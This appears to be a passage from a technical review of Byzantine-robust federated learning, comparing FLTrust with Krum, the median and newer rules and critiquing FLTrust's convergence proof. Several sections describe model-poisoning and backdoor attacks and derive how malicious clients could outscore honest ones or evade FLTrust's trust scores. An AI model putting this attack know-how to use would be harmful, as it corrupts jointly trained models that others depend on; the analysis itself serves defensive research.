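A fairer test would have let the other rules use the server's clean data too. Fang's team had already combined Krum and the trimmed mean with 100 validation examples in 2019, but the 2021 comparison leaves those combinations out. It also uses plain Krum instead of MultiKrum, which avoids most of the damage from relying on a single update. Krum's error of 0.54 on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence of how MultiKrum, the form practitioners prefer, would perform.

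The choice of attacks favours FLTrust less than it may seem. Fang's team designed the Krum and Trim attacks for the older rules, so we would expect those rules to have higher errors under them. If we ignore both attacks, FLTrust still has by far the lowest errors on CIFAR-10, where label flipping alone leaves Krum at 0.56 and the median at 0.45. On MNIST-0.5, the gaps mostly disappear once we ignore the two attacks, except under the adaptive attack. That attack was designed against FLTrust, yet it raised the median's error to 0.90, more than twice the median's error under the attack designed for it.

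An attack designed for a rule is therefore not necessarily the one that harms it most. In the bias tests, the adaptive attack was not the worst one for FLTrust either, so FLTrust's low errors under it show only that this attack failed.

### Independent tests

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) complain in *SoK* that researchers usually test defences in isolation and against few attacks. They built a shared benchmark, FLPoison, with 15 attacks and 17 defences. Several other groups have tested FLTrust directly against Krum or the median, and most rank it first, though not under every attack.

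The broadest of these tests comes from Mouri and colleagues, who used MultiKrum and tried attacks newer than those of 2021. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, 50 clients, 20% of them malicious, trained an AlexNet network on IID data. The first row of the table gives accuracy in percent, and the others give the percentage points of accuracy lost under each attack.

| | Median | MultiKrum | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
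| Accuracy without an attack | 82.4 | 81.6 | 80.2 |
| Min-Max | 20.5 | 20.6 | 7.7 |
| A Little Is Enough | 18.8 | 22.4 | 8.7 |
| XFED, reversed direction | 26.1 | 21.9 | 8.8 |
| XFED, reversed signs | 20.8 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| MPAF | 8.9 | 6.4 | 9.4 |
| PoisonedFL | 38.2 | 3.5 | 6.1 |

In Min-Max, the attackers move their update as far from the honest updates as they can while keeping its distance from each one within the largest distance between any two honest updates. A Little Is Enough shifts each parameter by a small multiple of its standard deviation across the honest updates. In XFED, Mouri's attack, each malicious client pushes against its own honest update without coordinating with the others. FLTrust loses much less accuracy than Krum and median under the first three attacks, because it checks an update's direction as well as its distance from the other updates.

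MultiKrum ends with higher accuracy than FLTrust under MPAF and PoisonedFL, two attacks that inject fake clients. It reaches 75.1% compared with 70.8% under MPAF, and 78.1% compared with 74.1% under PoisonedFL. One possible reason is that MultiKrum can exclude a distant update completely, while FLTrust rescales it and keeps part of it if its cosine similarity to the server's update is positive. FLTrust is also the least accurate of the three methods when there is no attack, so the 2021 ranking doesn't hold for MultiKrum on IID data.

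Mouri's team found a larger reversal on the phone-sensor data, where FLTrust lost 10.1 points under the A Little Is Enough attack, compared with 2.5 for MultiKrum and 0.4 for the median. They also ran versions of Fang's attack made for MultiKrum and the median, but none made for FLTrust, which gives FLTrust an advantage across the whole comparison.

FLTrust's lead is clearer in *FedReason* (2026), which proposes having a language model decide how to combine the updates. Three of the ten clients were malicious. When they reversed the signs of their updates, FLTrust reached 86.0% accuracy, close to the 87.8% without an attack, while Krum, the median and the trimmed mean reached between 51% and 57%. Under label flipping, FLTrust reached 86.2%, Krum 52.7%, and the median and trimmed mean 71% to 72%. All three older rules did worse under label flipping than plain averaging, which has no defence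 and reached 78.9%. These results come from two random seeds, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

*SWB-DM* counted how often accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to the level of guessing. This never happened to FLTrust in 64 configurations, but it happened to the median in 10, mostly under inner-product manipulation. In this attack, malicious clients send a negative multiple of the honest updates' sum. Zhang and colleagues explain that Krum and the median limit how far the global update can be from the honest average, but don't ensure that the two point in broadly the same direction. FLTrust does ensure that the global update points in broadly the same direction as the root update.

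*ATR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of federated learning methods, reports the opposite result. FLTrust's accuracy under attack was between about 11% and 15% in seven of eight tests, and 62% in the eighth. A trimmed-median rule stayed above 92% in all eight, while MultiKrum did about as badly as FLTrust. The collapse resembles FLTrust's failure in Cao's tests with a badly unbalanced root dataset, but poorly chosen training settings could also have caused it. In either case, implementing FLTrust can produce a far worse model than using the median.

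Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, included FLTrust in a study of intrusion detection, the task of finding attacks in network traffic. They list Krum as a baseline but report no results for it, and they did not test the median. The study is still relevant to the 2021 backdoor results. It used six random seeds and a root dataset of at least 1,024 examples, kept separate from the clients' data. On the main dataset, with two of ten clients malicious and a strong trigger, the attack succeeded 93% of the time with FLTrust and 95% with FedAvg. But FLTrust more than doubled the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, from 0.30 to 0.63.

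The 2% backdoor success rate on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't apply to backdoors in general. Rescaling defeats the Scaling attack, but it doesn't weaken a backdoor that works with updates of normal length. On another of Tusar and Sazid's datasets, FLTrust cut the success rate from nearly 100% to 59%, so the benefit also depends on the data.

### What each rule costs

To apply Krum, the server computes the distance between every pair of updates across all the model's parameters. That is 4,950 distances with 100 clients in a round, which is little work for a server, but about 50 million with 10,000 clients. For the median, the server sorts the clients' values separately for each parameter, so the work grows only slightly faster than the number of clients.

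FLTrust needs one cosine similarity per client and one extra training run, which takes the same time regardless of the number of clients. Perifanis and Pavlidis found that this added 6.4% to the running time with ten clients. Tusar and Sazid found almost no extra server time beyond training the root model. But unlike Krum and median, FLTrust requires someone to collect and label data.

The differences grow if the server must combine the updates without seeing them. *PRoVeFL* (2026) splits the work among several servers that compute on concealed updates, and tests this with 10 to 200 clients. The trimmed mean's computation then grows with the square of the number of clients, as Krum's does, because the servers have to compare all pairs of values. FLTrust's computation still grows in proportion to the number of clients.

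## The convergence theorem and malicious majorities

The guarantees for Krum, the median and MultiKrum no longer hold once half the clients are malicious. Researchers disagree about whether FLTrust has the same limit. *LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as able to tolerate a malicious majority, while *Bant* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2026) describes it as relying on an honest majority. Cao and colleagues claim in their Theorem 1 that the error stays bounded "for an arbitrary number of malicious clients". By our own calculation, set out below, this bound grows in every round, so it guarantees nothing about where training ends up.

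### What the theorem states

Let $F(w)$ be the expected loss of model $w$ over all possible examples, $w^*$ the model that minimises it, and $w^t$ the global model after $t$ rounds. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\lVert w^t - w^* \rVert \le (1-\rho)^t\, \lVert w^0 - w^* \rVert + \frac{12\alpha\Delta_1}{\rho}$$

$$\text{where}\quad 1-\rho = 2\alpha L + 24\alpha\Delta_2 + \sqrt{1 - \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu/L)^2}$$

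Each round multiplies the initial distance from the best model by $1-\rho$, and a fixed error remains because the root dataset is small. $\Delta_1$ measures the noise in the root update at the best model, and $\Delta_2$ measures the noise added as the model moves away from it. If $1-\rho$ were 0.9, less than 1% of the initial distance would remain after 50 rounds. If $1-\rho$ is above 1, the theorem's bound on the distance grows instead.

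The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The expected loss is $\mu$-strongly convex with an $L$-Lipschitz gradient. The curvature of its surface lies between $\mu$ and $L$ everywhere, so $\mu/L$ is 1 for a perfectly round bowl and close to 0 for a long, narrow one.
- The gradients of individual examples rarely stray far from their average.
- The clients' data and the root data come from one distribution.
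- Clients and server take one local step per round.

None of the six datasets in the 2021 experiments meets all of these conditions. The phone-sensor task uses logistic regression, whose loss is convex, but its data is not IID because each client holds one person's data. MNIST-0.1 has IID data but uses a neural network, whose loss is not convex. The proof also assumes that the server computes the root update from the whole root dataset, while in most of the experiments it used 32 examples at a time. These gaps would matter less if the bound worked in the simple case, since theorists often prove results for simpler cases than they test.

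### The proof

The proof sets the local learning rate to 1, so each update is a negative gradient. The ideal update, which a server with unlimited data would compute, is $u = -\nabla F(w)$. The proof, which has three main parts, bounds how far FLTrust's global update $g$ can be from $u$.

Lemma 2 covers a server that uses the ideal update itself. With $\alpha = \mu/(2L^2)$, each round multiplies the distance to $w^*$ by at most $\sqrt{1-\mu^2/(4L^2)}$. For $\mu/L = 0.1$ this factor is about 0.9987, so the distance is guaranteed to shrink each round, but perhaps only slowly.

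**Lemma 4** limits the error of the root update. With high probability, for every model $w$,

$$\lVert g_0 - u \rVert \le 8\Delta_2 \lVert w - w^* \rVert + 4\Delta_1$$

Cao's team adapt the argument from *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017), which proposes an aggregation rule that needs an honest majority. They choose a finite grid of models, show that the root gradient is accurate at every grid point, and use the smoothness of the loss to extend the result to the models in between.

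**Lemma 1** is the only part about the aggregation rule:

$$\lVert g - u \rVert \le 3\lVert g_0 - u \rVert + 2\lVert u \rVert$$

To combine the three, Cao's team add $\alpha$ times the error in $g$ to the distance that remains after an ideal step. Since the gradient is $L$-Lipschitz and vanishes at $w^*$, the ideal update has norm at most $L\lVert w - w^* \rVert$. The last term of Lemma 1 therefore adds $2\alpha L$ to the factor $1-\rho$.

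### The bound grows in every round

Lemma 2 requires $\alpha = \mu/(2L^2)$, which makes $2\alpha L$ equal to $\mu/L$. Even if the root dataset were unlimited, so that $\Delta_2 = 0$, the factor would be

$$1-\rho = \sqrt{1 - \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu/L)^2} + \mu/L$$

| $\mu/L$ | Factor with the ideal update (Lemma 2) | Factor in Theorem 1, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99999 | 1.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.9987 | 1.099 |
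| 0.5 | 0.968 | 1.468 |
| 1 | 0.866 | 1.866 |

The factor exceeds 1 for every loss function the theorem covers. With $x = \mu/L$, the square root is at least $1 - x^2/4$, so the sum is at least $1 + x - x^2/4$, which is above 1 for any $x$ between 0 and 1. At $x = 0.1$, the theorem allows the model to be about 12,000 times as far from the optimum after 100 rounds as it was at the start.

A smaller step size slows the growth of the bound, but no step size stops it. If the bowl-shaped loss has curvature $\mu$ in some direction, an ideal step in that direction leaves at least a fraction $1 - \alpha\mu$ of the distance, so even a sharper version of Lemma 2 could not give a factor below $1 - \alpha\mu$. Adding $2\alpha L$ gives at least $1 + \alpha(2L - \mu)$, and $\mu$ is never larger than $L$, so the total is at least $1 + \alpha L$.

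Cao and colleagues state their limit, a final error of at most $12\alpha\Delta_1/\rho$, for the case $|1-\rho| < 1$. This case never occurs because $\rho$ is negative, which also makes the stated error limit negative. At $t = 0$, the printed inequality would make the initial distance smaller than itself. The mistake is in the last line of the proof, where they sum a geometric series with a formula that is valid only for factors below 1.

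FLTrust may still tolerate a malicious majority when the bound is useless, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

### Why Lemma 1 is too weak

Lemma 1 uses only the lengths of the updates. The global update is never longer than the root update $g_0$, so the distance between the two is at most $2\lVert g_0 \rVert$. The same bound holds for any vector no longer than $g_0$, including $-g_0$, which would move the model directly uphill on the loss. The cut-off at zero rules out such an update, but the lemma does not use the cut-off.

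A better bound is easy to get. Every accepted update has a positive inner product with the root update, and so does their weighted average. Therefore

$$\lVert g - g_0 \rVert^2 = \lVert g \rVert^2 + \lVert g_0 \rVert^2 - 2\langle g, g_0\rangle \le 2\lVert g_0 \rVert^2$$

and the distance is at most $\sqrt 2$ times the root update's length instead of twice. At $\mu/L = 0.1$ the factor falls from 1.099 to 1.069, so the bound still grows. An update perpendicular to the root update is $\sqrt 2$ root lengths away from it and makes no progress. Even an update of zero, which leaves the model where it is, is only one root length away. To prove progress from a distance alone, we would need a limit below one.

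No proof could establish convergence for an arbitrary number of malicious clients, because the claim is false when all of them are malicious. One counterexample uses the loss $F(w) = \frac12\lVert w\rVert^2$, which has its minimum at $(0, 0)$. The model is at $(1, 0)$, and the root update, $(-1, 0)$, leads exactly to the minimum. Every client sends $(-0.01,\ 1)$, which has a cosine of 0.01 with the root update. The server accepts all these updates and, since their scores are equal, moves in their shared direction. With $\alpha = \frac12$, the value that Lemma 2 prescribes for this loss, the new model is about $(0.995,\ 0.5)$. Its distance from the minimum has grown by 11%, and the attackers can repeat this in every round.

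### What a few honest clients would guarantee

A sound guarantee needs at least some honest clients. It can start from $P$, the progress of the global update along the root direction as a fraction of the root update's length. Suppose $h$ of the $n$ clients are honest and have an average trust score of $c$. If we let the attackers choose whatever scores reduce $P$ the most, we get

$$P \ge \frac{2c}{1 + \sqrt{n/h}}$$

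With $c = 0.3$ and 100 clients, this minimum is 0.30 if all are honest, 0.19 if 20 are, and 0.05 if only one is. An overwhelming majority of malicious clients can slow progress along the root direction but not stop it.

If the root update were exact, that would be enough for convergence. With $\alpha = P/L$, using the minimum value of $P$, each round would multiply the excess loss $F(w) - F(w^*)$ by at most $1 - P^2\mu/L$. This factor is below 1, but only slightly. For $\mu/L = 0.1$ and 20 honest clients, it is 0.997. A server with an exact root update would do far better training alone, with a factor of $1 - \mu/L = 0.9$.

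Attackers can exploit noise in the root update, and the argument holds only while the root update's error is shorter than $P$ times its length. In the earlier noise estimate, with a noise scale of 64, client batches of 32 and 80% of clients malicious, the server would need about 500 root examples per step. At a noise scale of 640, typical of later training, it would need about 35,000. Real attacks may be much weaker than the worst case assumed here, but both figures are far above the 32 examples per step that Cao's team used.

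### A stricter test

An older method shows what Lemma 1 would need. In 2019, Cao and Lai, in *Distributed Gradient Descent Algorithm Robust to an Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, also had the server compute a gradient on a small clean dataset. (This is Xinyang Cao, not the Xiaoyu Cao of FLTrust.) Their server accepts a worker's gradient $g_j$ only if it is close to the server's own gradient $g_0$:

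$$\lVert g_j - g_0 \rVert \le \xi\, \lVert g_0 \rVert$$

It then averages the accepted gradients with its own, weighting each by the number of examples used to compute it. AFLGuard, a later method for asynchronous training, uses the same kind of distance test.

In Cao and Lai's version of Lemma 1, the coefficients are $1+\xi$ and $\xi$ instead of 3 and 2. Setting $\xi = 2$ turns their convergence theorem into FLTrust's, including the constants 24 and 12. A server using their test with $\xi = 2$ would accept the exact reverse of its own gradient. FLTrust's cut-off corresponds to $\xi = \sqrt 2$, since a rescaled update at a right angle to the root update is $\sqrt 2$ times the root update's length away from it.

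For small enough $\xi$, Cao and Lai's bound does contract. By our calculation, and leaving out the noise terms, this requires

$$\xi < \frac{\mu}{2L}$$

and a sufficiently small step. For $\mu/L = 0.1$, the limit is 0.05, so the server could accept only gradients within about three degrees of its own. Few honest clients would pass. In the noise estimate with batches of 32, two honest gradients typically differ by 1.15 times the length of either one.

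Cao and Lai therefore tie $\xi$ to the amount of clean data. They prove that if the server's dataset is sufficiently large, an honest worker will probably pass when $\xi$ is a constant times $|S_0|^{-1/4}$, where $|S_0|$ is the size of that dataset. In a simulated regression problem with 1,000 clean examples, they used $\xi = 0.27$. But the curvature of that problem varied by a factor of 100, so the bound contracts only for $\xi$ below 0.005. Under their formula, with the same constant, the server would need about 8 billion clean examples to reach that value.

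In the simulation, the method nevertheless converged with 90 of 100 workers sending reversed gradients, and it beat a server that trained on the clean data alone. With 60 such workers, it reached a target loss in 140 iterations, while the server alone needed 300.

The limit on $\xi$ comes from measuring progress by distance to the optimum. If we instead measure progress by loss and assume an exact server gradient, any $\xi$ below 1 is enough. With $\alpha = 1/L$, each round then multiplies the excess loss by at most $1 - (1-\xi^2)\mu/L$. This bound holds even if every worker is malicious, because no accepted gradient can cancel the server's. FLTrust would get the same protection if it accepted only updates whose cosine similarity to the server's update is above $\frac12$, but this would probably have excluded most honest clients in Cao's experiments.

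Cao and Lai also point out that without an assumption about how many workers are honest, any such bound must cover the case where none are, so it cannot be better than the bound for a server that ignores every worker. The same limit applies to FLTrust's bound, whose proof never uses the honest clients' data. Cao and Lai can prove a tighter bound when the server knows an upper limit on the number of attackers.

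### How the error grows with the model

Even if the factor were below 1, the remaining error would be large for a neural network. Its size depends on

$$\Delta_1 = \sigma_1 \sqrt{2 \cdot \frac{\log(3/\delta) + d \log 6}{|D_0|}}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters, $|D_0|$ is the number of root examples, and $\sigma_1$ limits how much one example's gradient varies in any single direction. With 100 root examples and 140,000 parameters, about the size of the network that Cao's team trained on digits, $\Delta_1$ is roughly 71 times $\sigma_1$. To bring it down to $\sigma_1$, the server would need about 500,000 root examples. A model with a billion parameters and 100 root examples would have a $\Delta_1$ of about 6,000 times $\sigma_1$.

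The formula is pessimistic because it treats every direction as being as noisy as the noisiest one. It also works poorly for models that have more parameters than the server has examples. The formula for $\Delta_2$ takes the square root of a sum that includes $\frac12 d \log(|D_0|/d)$. For the digit network this term is about $-3.6d$, and unless the other terms outweigh it, the sum is negative and $\Delta_2$ is not a real number. Lemma 4 also requires $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ to stay below limits set by the tails of the gradient distribution, but the theorem omits this condition.

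*High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) removes the growth with $\sqrt d$ by using the clean data only where needed. The server finds the directions in which the clients' gradients vary most and discards gradients that lie far out in those directions. It repeats this until the remaining variation is small in all but a few directions. It then uses its own clean gradient in those few directions and the clients' average in the rest.

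If a fifth of the clients are honest, the theory requires slightly more than 40 such directions. The clean gradient then has to be accurate in about 40 directions instead of 140,000, and a hundred examples may be enough for that. The resulting error matches, up to constant factors, a lower bound that the team prove holds for any method.

The theorem from Liu and Huang's team requires the number of clients to grow in proportion to the number of parameters divided by the honest share. Ignoring constants, the digit network would need 700,000 clients if a fifth were honest. The theorem also assumes that the attacker does not know the server's clean data, while Cao's adaptive attacker knows the root update in every round. Like FLTrust's theorem, it assumes IID data and a strongly convex loss, but its factor per round really is below 1.

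### A list of models instead of one

LiD-FL uses no server data, so by the symmetry argument its server cannot always pick one correct model. Liu and Shan's team instead has the server keep a short list of $q$ models and guarantees that at least one is good. Each round works as follows.

1. The server picks one model from the list and one client, both at random, and that client trains the model.
2. The server adds the result to the list, which now holds $q+1$ models, and sends the list to all clients.
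3. Every client votes for one model. Honest clients choose the one with the lowest loss on their own validation data.
4. The server deletes the model with the fewest votes.

If 40% of the clients are honest, a list of two models is long enough. Each vote then has three candidates. If the honest clients agree on the best one, it gets at least 40% of the votes, and a model with more than a third of the votes cannot come last. In general, the list length $q$ must be at least $1/\gamma$ rounded down, where $\gamma$ is the share of clients that are honest. The server therefore has to know a lower bound on $\gamma$.

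For IID data and a strongly convex loss, Liu and Shan's team prove that the best model on the list converges to within some error of the optimum. Progress is slow because a round is certain to help only if the server happens to pick both the best model and an honest client. With two models and 40% of clients honest, that chance is at least one in five. The error is proportional to $q/\gamma$, which is 1 when all clients are honest, 5 when 40% are, and 25 when 20% are.

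The proof also requires enough clients for the votes to be reliable. Suppose training lasts 1,000 rounds, 40% of clients are honest, and each client's loss estimate is accurate with probability 0.99. The theorem's formula then requires about 91 clients for a 95% chance of success.

The experiments used 35 clients. With 60% of them malicious, a neural network for handwritten characters reached between 71% and 73% accuracy under all six attacks. Median aggregation never exceeded 34%, and a rule that limits the length of updates did well only against random noise, where it reached 78%. Liu and Shan's team did not test FLTrust. They also report the accuracy of the best model on the final list, which the server could not identify by itself. Each client must use its own data to choose a model, so every honest client in effect supplies its own root dataset.

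### Scoring clients by the loss they remove

Bant returns to server data but replaces the cosine with a direct test. Molodtsov and colleagues give the server a trial function $\hat f$, the average loss on $N$ clean examples. For each client's gradient $g_i$, the server computes how much a step along it would lower that loss:

$$\theta_i = \hat f(w) - \hat f(w - \alpha g_i)$$

It sets negative values to zero, then divides each value by the total to get weights. It blends these weights with those of the previous round to protect honest clients that occasionally send a bad gradient. It still ignores any gradient that would raise the trial loss in the current round.

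It is easiest to see why this works against a majority if we leave out the blending. When the loss is convex, a step along the weighted average lowers the trial loss by at least the weighted average of the $\theta_i$. Clients with larger $\theta_i$ have more weight, so this weighted average is at least the plain average over all $n$ clients, with rejected ones counted as zero. Attackers can therefore dilute the honest clients' contribution but can't make it negative.

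The theorem requires only one honest client in each round. If at least $G$ of the $n$ clients are honest in every round, the term that shrinks as training goes on is proportional to $n/G$, so training may take five times as long when 80% of clients are malicious. The other terms do not vanish with more rounds at a fixed step size. They depend on gradient noise, on differences between the clients' data, and on the size $N$ of the trial dataset, whose contribution falls roughly as $1/N$.

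In a second version, AutoBant, the server searches for the weights that minimise the trial loss. This removes the factor $n/G$ and extends the proof to non-convex losses, which include those of neural networks. The proof assumes that the server solves this minimisation almost exactly in every round. Both versions require more server computation than FLTrust, because the server has to evaluate the trial loss for every client in the first version and many times during the search in AutoBant.

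Molodtsov's team report a mistake in the proof for Zeno, the earlier method with a similar score. In it, Xie's team treated the new model's trial loss as an unbiased estimate of its true loss, although the server had used the same trial examples to choose that model. Bant's proof accounts for this through the term that depends on $N$.

The team then compared the methods on heart recordings from five hospitals, with 100 records from a separate public dataset as the trial data. The table gives the G-mean, the square root of sensitivity times specificity, for detecting atrial fibrillation. A model that gives every patient the same answer scores zero.

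| Attack | Malicious hospitals | FLTrust | Bant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 5 | 0.952 | 0.953 |
| Label flipping | 3 of 5 | 0.952 | 0.956 |
| Random gradients | 3 of 5 | 0.617 | 0.948 |
| Inner-product manipulation | 4 of 5 | 0.061 | 0.946 |
| A Little Is Enough | 2 of 5 | 0.017 | 0.947 |

Molodtsov and colleagues found that FLTrust withstood label flipping by three hospitals but collapsed when only two used the A Little Is Enough attack. These results do not fit their explanation that FLTrust failed because it needs an honest majority. A poor root update is a more likely cause. Inner-product manipulation reverses the honest average, so FLTrust rejects it if the root update points even roughly the same way as that average. Random gradients should score close to zero and matter only if honest clients do too. The root data may have differed too much from the hospitals' own recordings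 if they came from the same public dataset as the trial data.

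## Attacks on FLTrust and the share of malicious clients it withstands

Theorem 1 does not show that FLTrust can withstand a majority of malicious clients. The evidence for that claim comes from experiments, and its strength depends on the attacks tested. In 2021, Cao and colleagues designed an attack specifically for FLTrust and ran tests with up to 95% malicious clients. Most later tests use stronger or more varied attacks but far fewer malicious clients.

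### The adaptive attack of 2021

The attack applies Fang's general method to FLTrust's formula. Let $g$ be the global update if the $m$ malicious clients behaved honestly, and $g'$ the global update when they send poisoned updates $g'_1, \dots, g'_m$. The attacker chooses these to solve

$$\max_{g'_1,\dots,g'_m}\ s^{\top}(g - g')$$

where $s$ contains the sign of each parameter in $g$, +1 or −1. The objective adds up how far the attack moves each parameter against its unattacked direction. If $g = (1.2,\ -0.5)$ and the attack changes it to $(0.8,\ 0.1)$, the objective is $0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0$.

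The attacker knows the root update, every honest update and every trust score. FLTrust ignores the length of an update, so the attacker only has to search for the direction of each malicious update.

1. It takes the updates that the Trim attack would send and scales each to length 1.
2. It adds a random vector to one malicious update and computes how much the objective changes.
3. It moves the update along the random vector if the objective rose, or the opposite way if it fell, and scales the result back to length 1.
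4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 ten times for each malicious client in turn, and goes through all the malicious clients ten times.

Each malicious client then scales its final direction to the length of the root update and sends it. The method is called gradient-free because the attacker estimates the gradient of the objective from random trials. Cao's team say computing the gradient exactly is impractical because it involves a large matrix of derivatives.

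### How strong a test the search is

The exact gradient is easy to compute. If a malicious update has a positive score, differentiating FLTrust's formula gives a gradient that combines only two vectors, $s$ and the root update. (This derivation and the estimates in the rest of this subsection are our own.) The best malicious update is therefore a mixture of the root update, which gives it a positive score, and $-s$, which makes it harmful. The attacker knows both vectors and could find the best mixture by trying different proportions.

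The random search is much less efficient. The digit network has about 140,000 parameters, and each malicious update gets 100 random trials. If the gradient stayed the same throughout, the combined result would have a cosine of only about 0.03 with it. The trials are also coarse, because with the paper's settings the random vector added in step 2 is about 1.3 times as long as the update. The measured change is therefore a poor guide to the slope nearby.

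Starting the search from the Trim attack's updates also causes a problem, because they oppose the honest ones and so will often have a trust score of zero. Small changes to such an update leave its score at zero and the objective unchanged, so the search has no slope to follow. A random trial typically changes the cosine by about 0.004, so an update that starts at a cosine of −0.1 would practically never reach a positive score.

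The published results fit this explanation. With a balanced root dataset, FLTrust's error to two decimals is the same under the adaptive attack as under the plain Trim attack on all six datasets, so the search apparently added almost nothing to its starting point. The search did have an effect when the root dataset was badly biased: on MNIST-0.5 with a bias probability of 0.8, the error was 0.16 under the Trim attack and 0.90 under the adaptive attack.

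The low errors in the main experiments are therefore weak evidence that FLTrust can withstand an attacker who knows the rule. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist and leave them to future work.

### How malicious clients can outscore honest ones

An attacker who knows the root update can send updates that score higher than honest ones. As an example of our own, suppose there are 100 clients, every honest client scores 0.4, and the malicious clients all send the same update, which scores 0.7.

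| | 20 malicious clients | 60 malicious clients |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of honest scores | 32 | 16 |
| Sum of malicious scores | 14 | 42 |
| Malicious share of the weight | 30% | 72% |
| Malicious sideways push, in root lengths | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Progress in the root direction, in root lengths | 0.49 | 0.62 |

A malicious update with a cosine of 0.7 to the root update has a perpendicular component of $\sqrt{1 - 0.7^2} = 0.71$ times the root update's length. With 72% of the weight, the attackers push the model sideways by about half the length of the root update. The model also moves further in the root direction than the 0.4 it would move without attackers, so the fit to the root examples would look better than usual.

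An attacker can outscore honest clients without seeing the root update. If honest clients score 0.4 only because of noise in their batches and the server's, an attacker with plenty of clean data could compute a nearly noise-free update, which would score about $\sqrt{0.4} = 0.63$. The attacker could then add a harmful component that lowers the score but keeps it above 0.4.

A sideways push does the most damage when it opposes the ideal direction, meaning the direction that would reduce the error on all the data. Let $a$ be the cosine between the root update and the ideal direction. If honest clients and the server draw batches of the same size from the same distribution, honest updates also have a cosine of $a$ with the ideal direction, and their average score is about $a^2$. An honest client's weighted contribution to progress is then about $a^2 \cdot a = a^3$.

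A malicious update that earns a score $x$ can at worst have a cosine of $ax - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-x^2)}$ with the ideal direction. Multiplying by its weight $x$ and choosing the worst $x$ gives a contribution of $-(1-a)/2$. With malicious fraction $m$, the model moves in the right direction only if

$$(1-m)\,a^3 > m\,\frac{1-a}{2}$$

The table gives the average honest score needed to satisfy this condition.

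| Malicious fraction | Honest score needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.17 |
| 40% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.35 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 80% | 0.59 |
| 90% | 0.74 |

When honest clients score 0.4, attackers can stop progress by controlling about 58% of the clients. In the earlier noise estimate for batches of 32, honest clients' scores fell from about 0.33 to 0.11 during training. At 0.11, attackers would need only about a tenth of the clients.

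An attack that stops progress late in training may do little harm, because the model is already accurate by then. If the attack makes the model worse, the honest gradients grow, honest scores rise, and the attackers lose influence. The condition therefore shows how far training can get under the worst attack but doesn't give the final error. It also assumes that the attacker knows the root update and can estimate the ideal direction by averaging honest updates. Still, the share of malicious clients FLTrust can withstand depends on how closely honest updates agree with the root update, so there is no fixed limit such as one half.

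### Results as the malicious fraction rises

Cao's team varied the share of malicious clients from 0 to 95% on MNIST-0.5. They report that FLTrust withstood up to 90% malicious clients under both existing attacks and their own adaptive attacks, with errors similar to those of FedAvg without an attack. The Scaling attack's success rate stayed close to zero even at 95%.

The older rules failed at much smaller shares of malicious clients. The Krum attack raised Krum's error to 0.90 with 10% of clients malicious. The errors of the trimmed mean and the median exceeded 0.85 at 40%, though the adaptive attack had already raised the median's error to 0.90 at 20%.

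Cao and colleagues also report results for the adaptive attack alone on all six datasets. They again count FLTrust as successful if its error is similar to FedAvg's without an attack, and summarise the results as follows.

| Dataset | Malicious fraction withstood |
|---|---|
| MNIST-0.1 | over 60% |
| MNIST-0.5 | over 40% |
| Fashion-MNIST | up to 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | up to 60% |
| HAR | up to 40% |
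| CH-MNIST | over 40% |

The two accounts of MNIST-0.5 are hard to reconcile. For the same dataset, attack and standard of success, one gives a limit of 90% and the other "over 40%". "Over 40%" would be an odd way to describe 90%, especially next to "over 60%" for MNIST-0.1. The paper's abstract also gives 40% to 60% for adaptive attacks. The safest reading is that FLTrust withstood 90% malicious clients under the older attacks and between 40% and 60% under the adaptive one.

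On that reading, the adaptive tests show FLTrust withstanding a malicious majority on only three of the six datasets (MNIST-0.1, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). On the other three, the reported limits do not clearly reach half of the clients.

The 90% result is easier to achieve than it sounds, because the server gives little or no weight to most updates from label flipping and the Krum and Trim attacks. If the attackers' updates score zero, adding more attackers does not change the global update. If the server rejects 90 of 100 clients, the ten honest clients still have about 6,000 digit images in total, enough to train a good classifier.

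### PoisonedFL: the same push in every round

The 2021 attack starts over in every round, so its effects can cancel out over time. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) measured this in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* for Fang's attack on MNIST when the server used the trimmed mean. In roughly the first 1,000 rounds, about 10% of the signs in the malicious updates changed from one round to the next, and the model's error was high. Later, more than 40% changed each round, and the model recovered.

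In the PoisonedFL attack, the attacker picks +1 or −1 at random for each parameter before training and pushes the parameter in that direction every round. The attacker sees only the global models the server sends out. It uses the last change in the global model to estimate how much honest updates change each parameter, and gives its own updates similar proportions. Its updates start at eight times the length of the last global change, and it shortens them if the model has not moved in the chosen directions over the past 50 rounds.

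Xie and colleagues tested the PoisonedFL attack against nine aggregation methods, including FLTrust, on five datasets. The default setting had 240 fake clients and 1,200 genuine ones, so attackers made up about 17% of the total. The attack raised the error by between 15.84 and 90.67 percentage points in all 45 cases, so FLTrust's error rose by at least 15.84 points on every dataset. Two of Xie's colleagues, Fang and Gong, also helped design FLTrust.

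The attack may work on FLTrust because small effects can add up when the direction never changes, even though rescaling makes the careful choice of length irrelevant and a random direction should be almost perpendicular to the root update. Suppose a round includes 120 genuine clients that score 0.1 each and 24 fake ones, and chance alone moves a cosine by about 0.03. The fake updates would be accepted about half the time and would then have about 5% of the weight. On average, they would move the model by about 2% of the root update's length per round, or about 57 times that length over 2,500 rounds if the length stayed the same.

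This calculation is our own, and it leaves out a correction built into FLTrust. Once the model has moved far enough to raise the error on the root examples, the root update will point back against the attack and the server will reject the fake updates. PoisonedFL can therefore keep moving the model only while the damage does not show up as error on the root examples. Such damage is easier to miss when the root dataset is small.

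Mouri and colleagues tested the same attack and got a very different result. Across nine settings with 20% fake clients, PoisonedFL lowered FLTrust's accuracy by at most 7.2 points, and on the phone-sensor data accuracy was half a point higher with the attack than without it. The table compares the two sets of experiments on MNIST.

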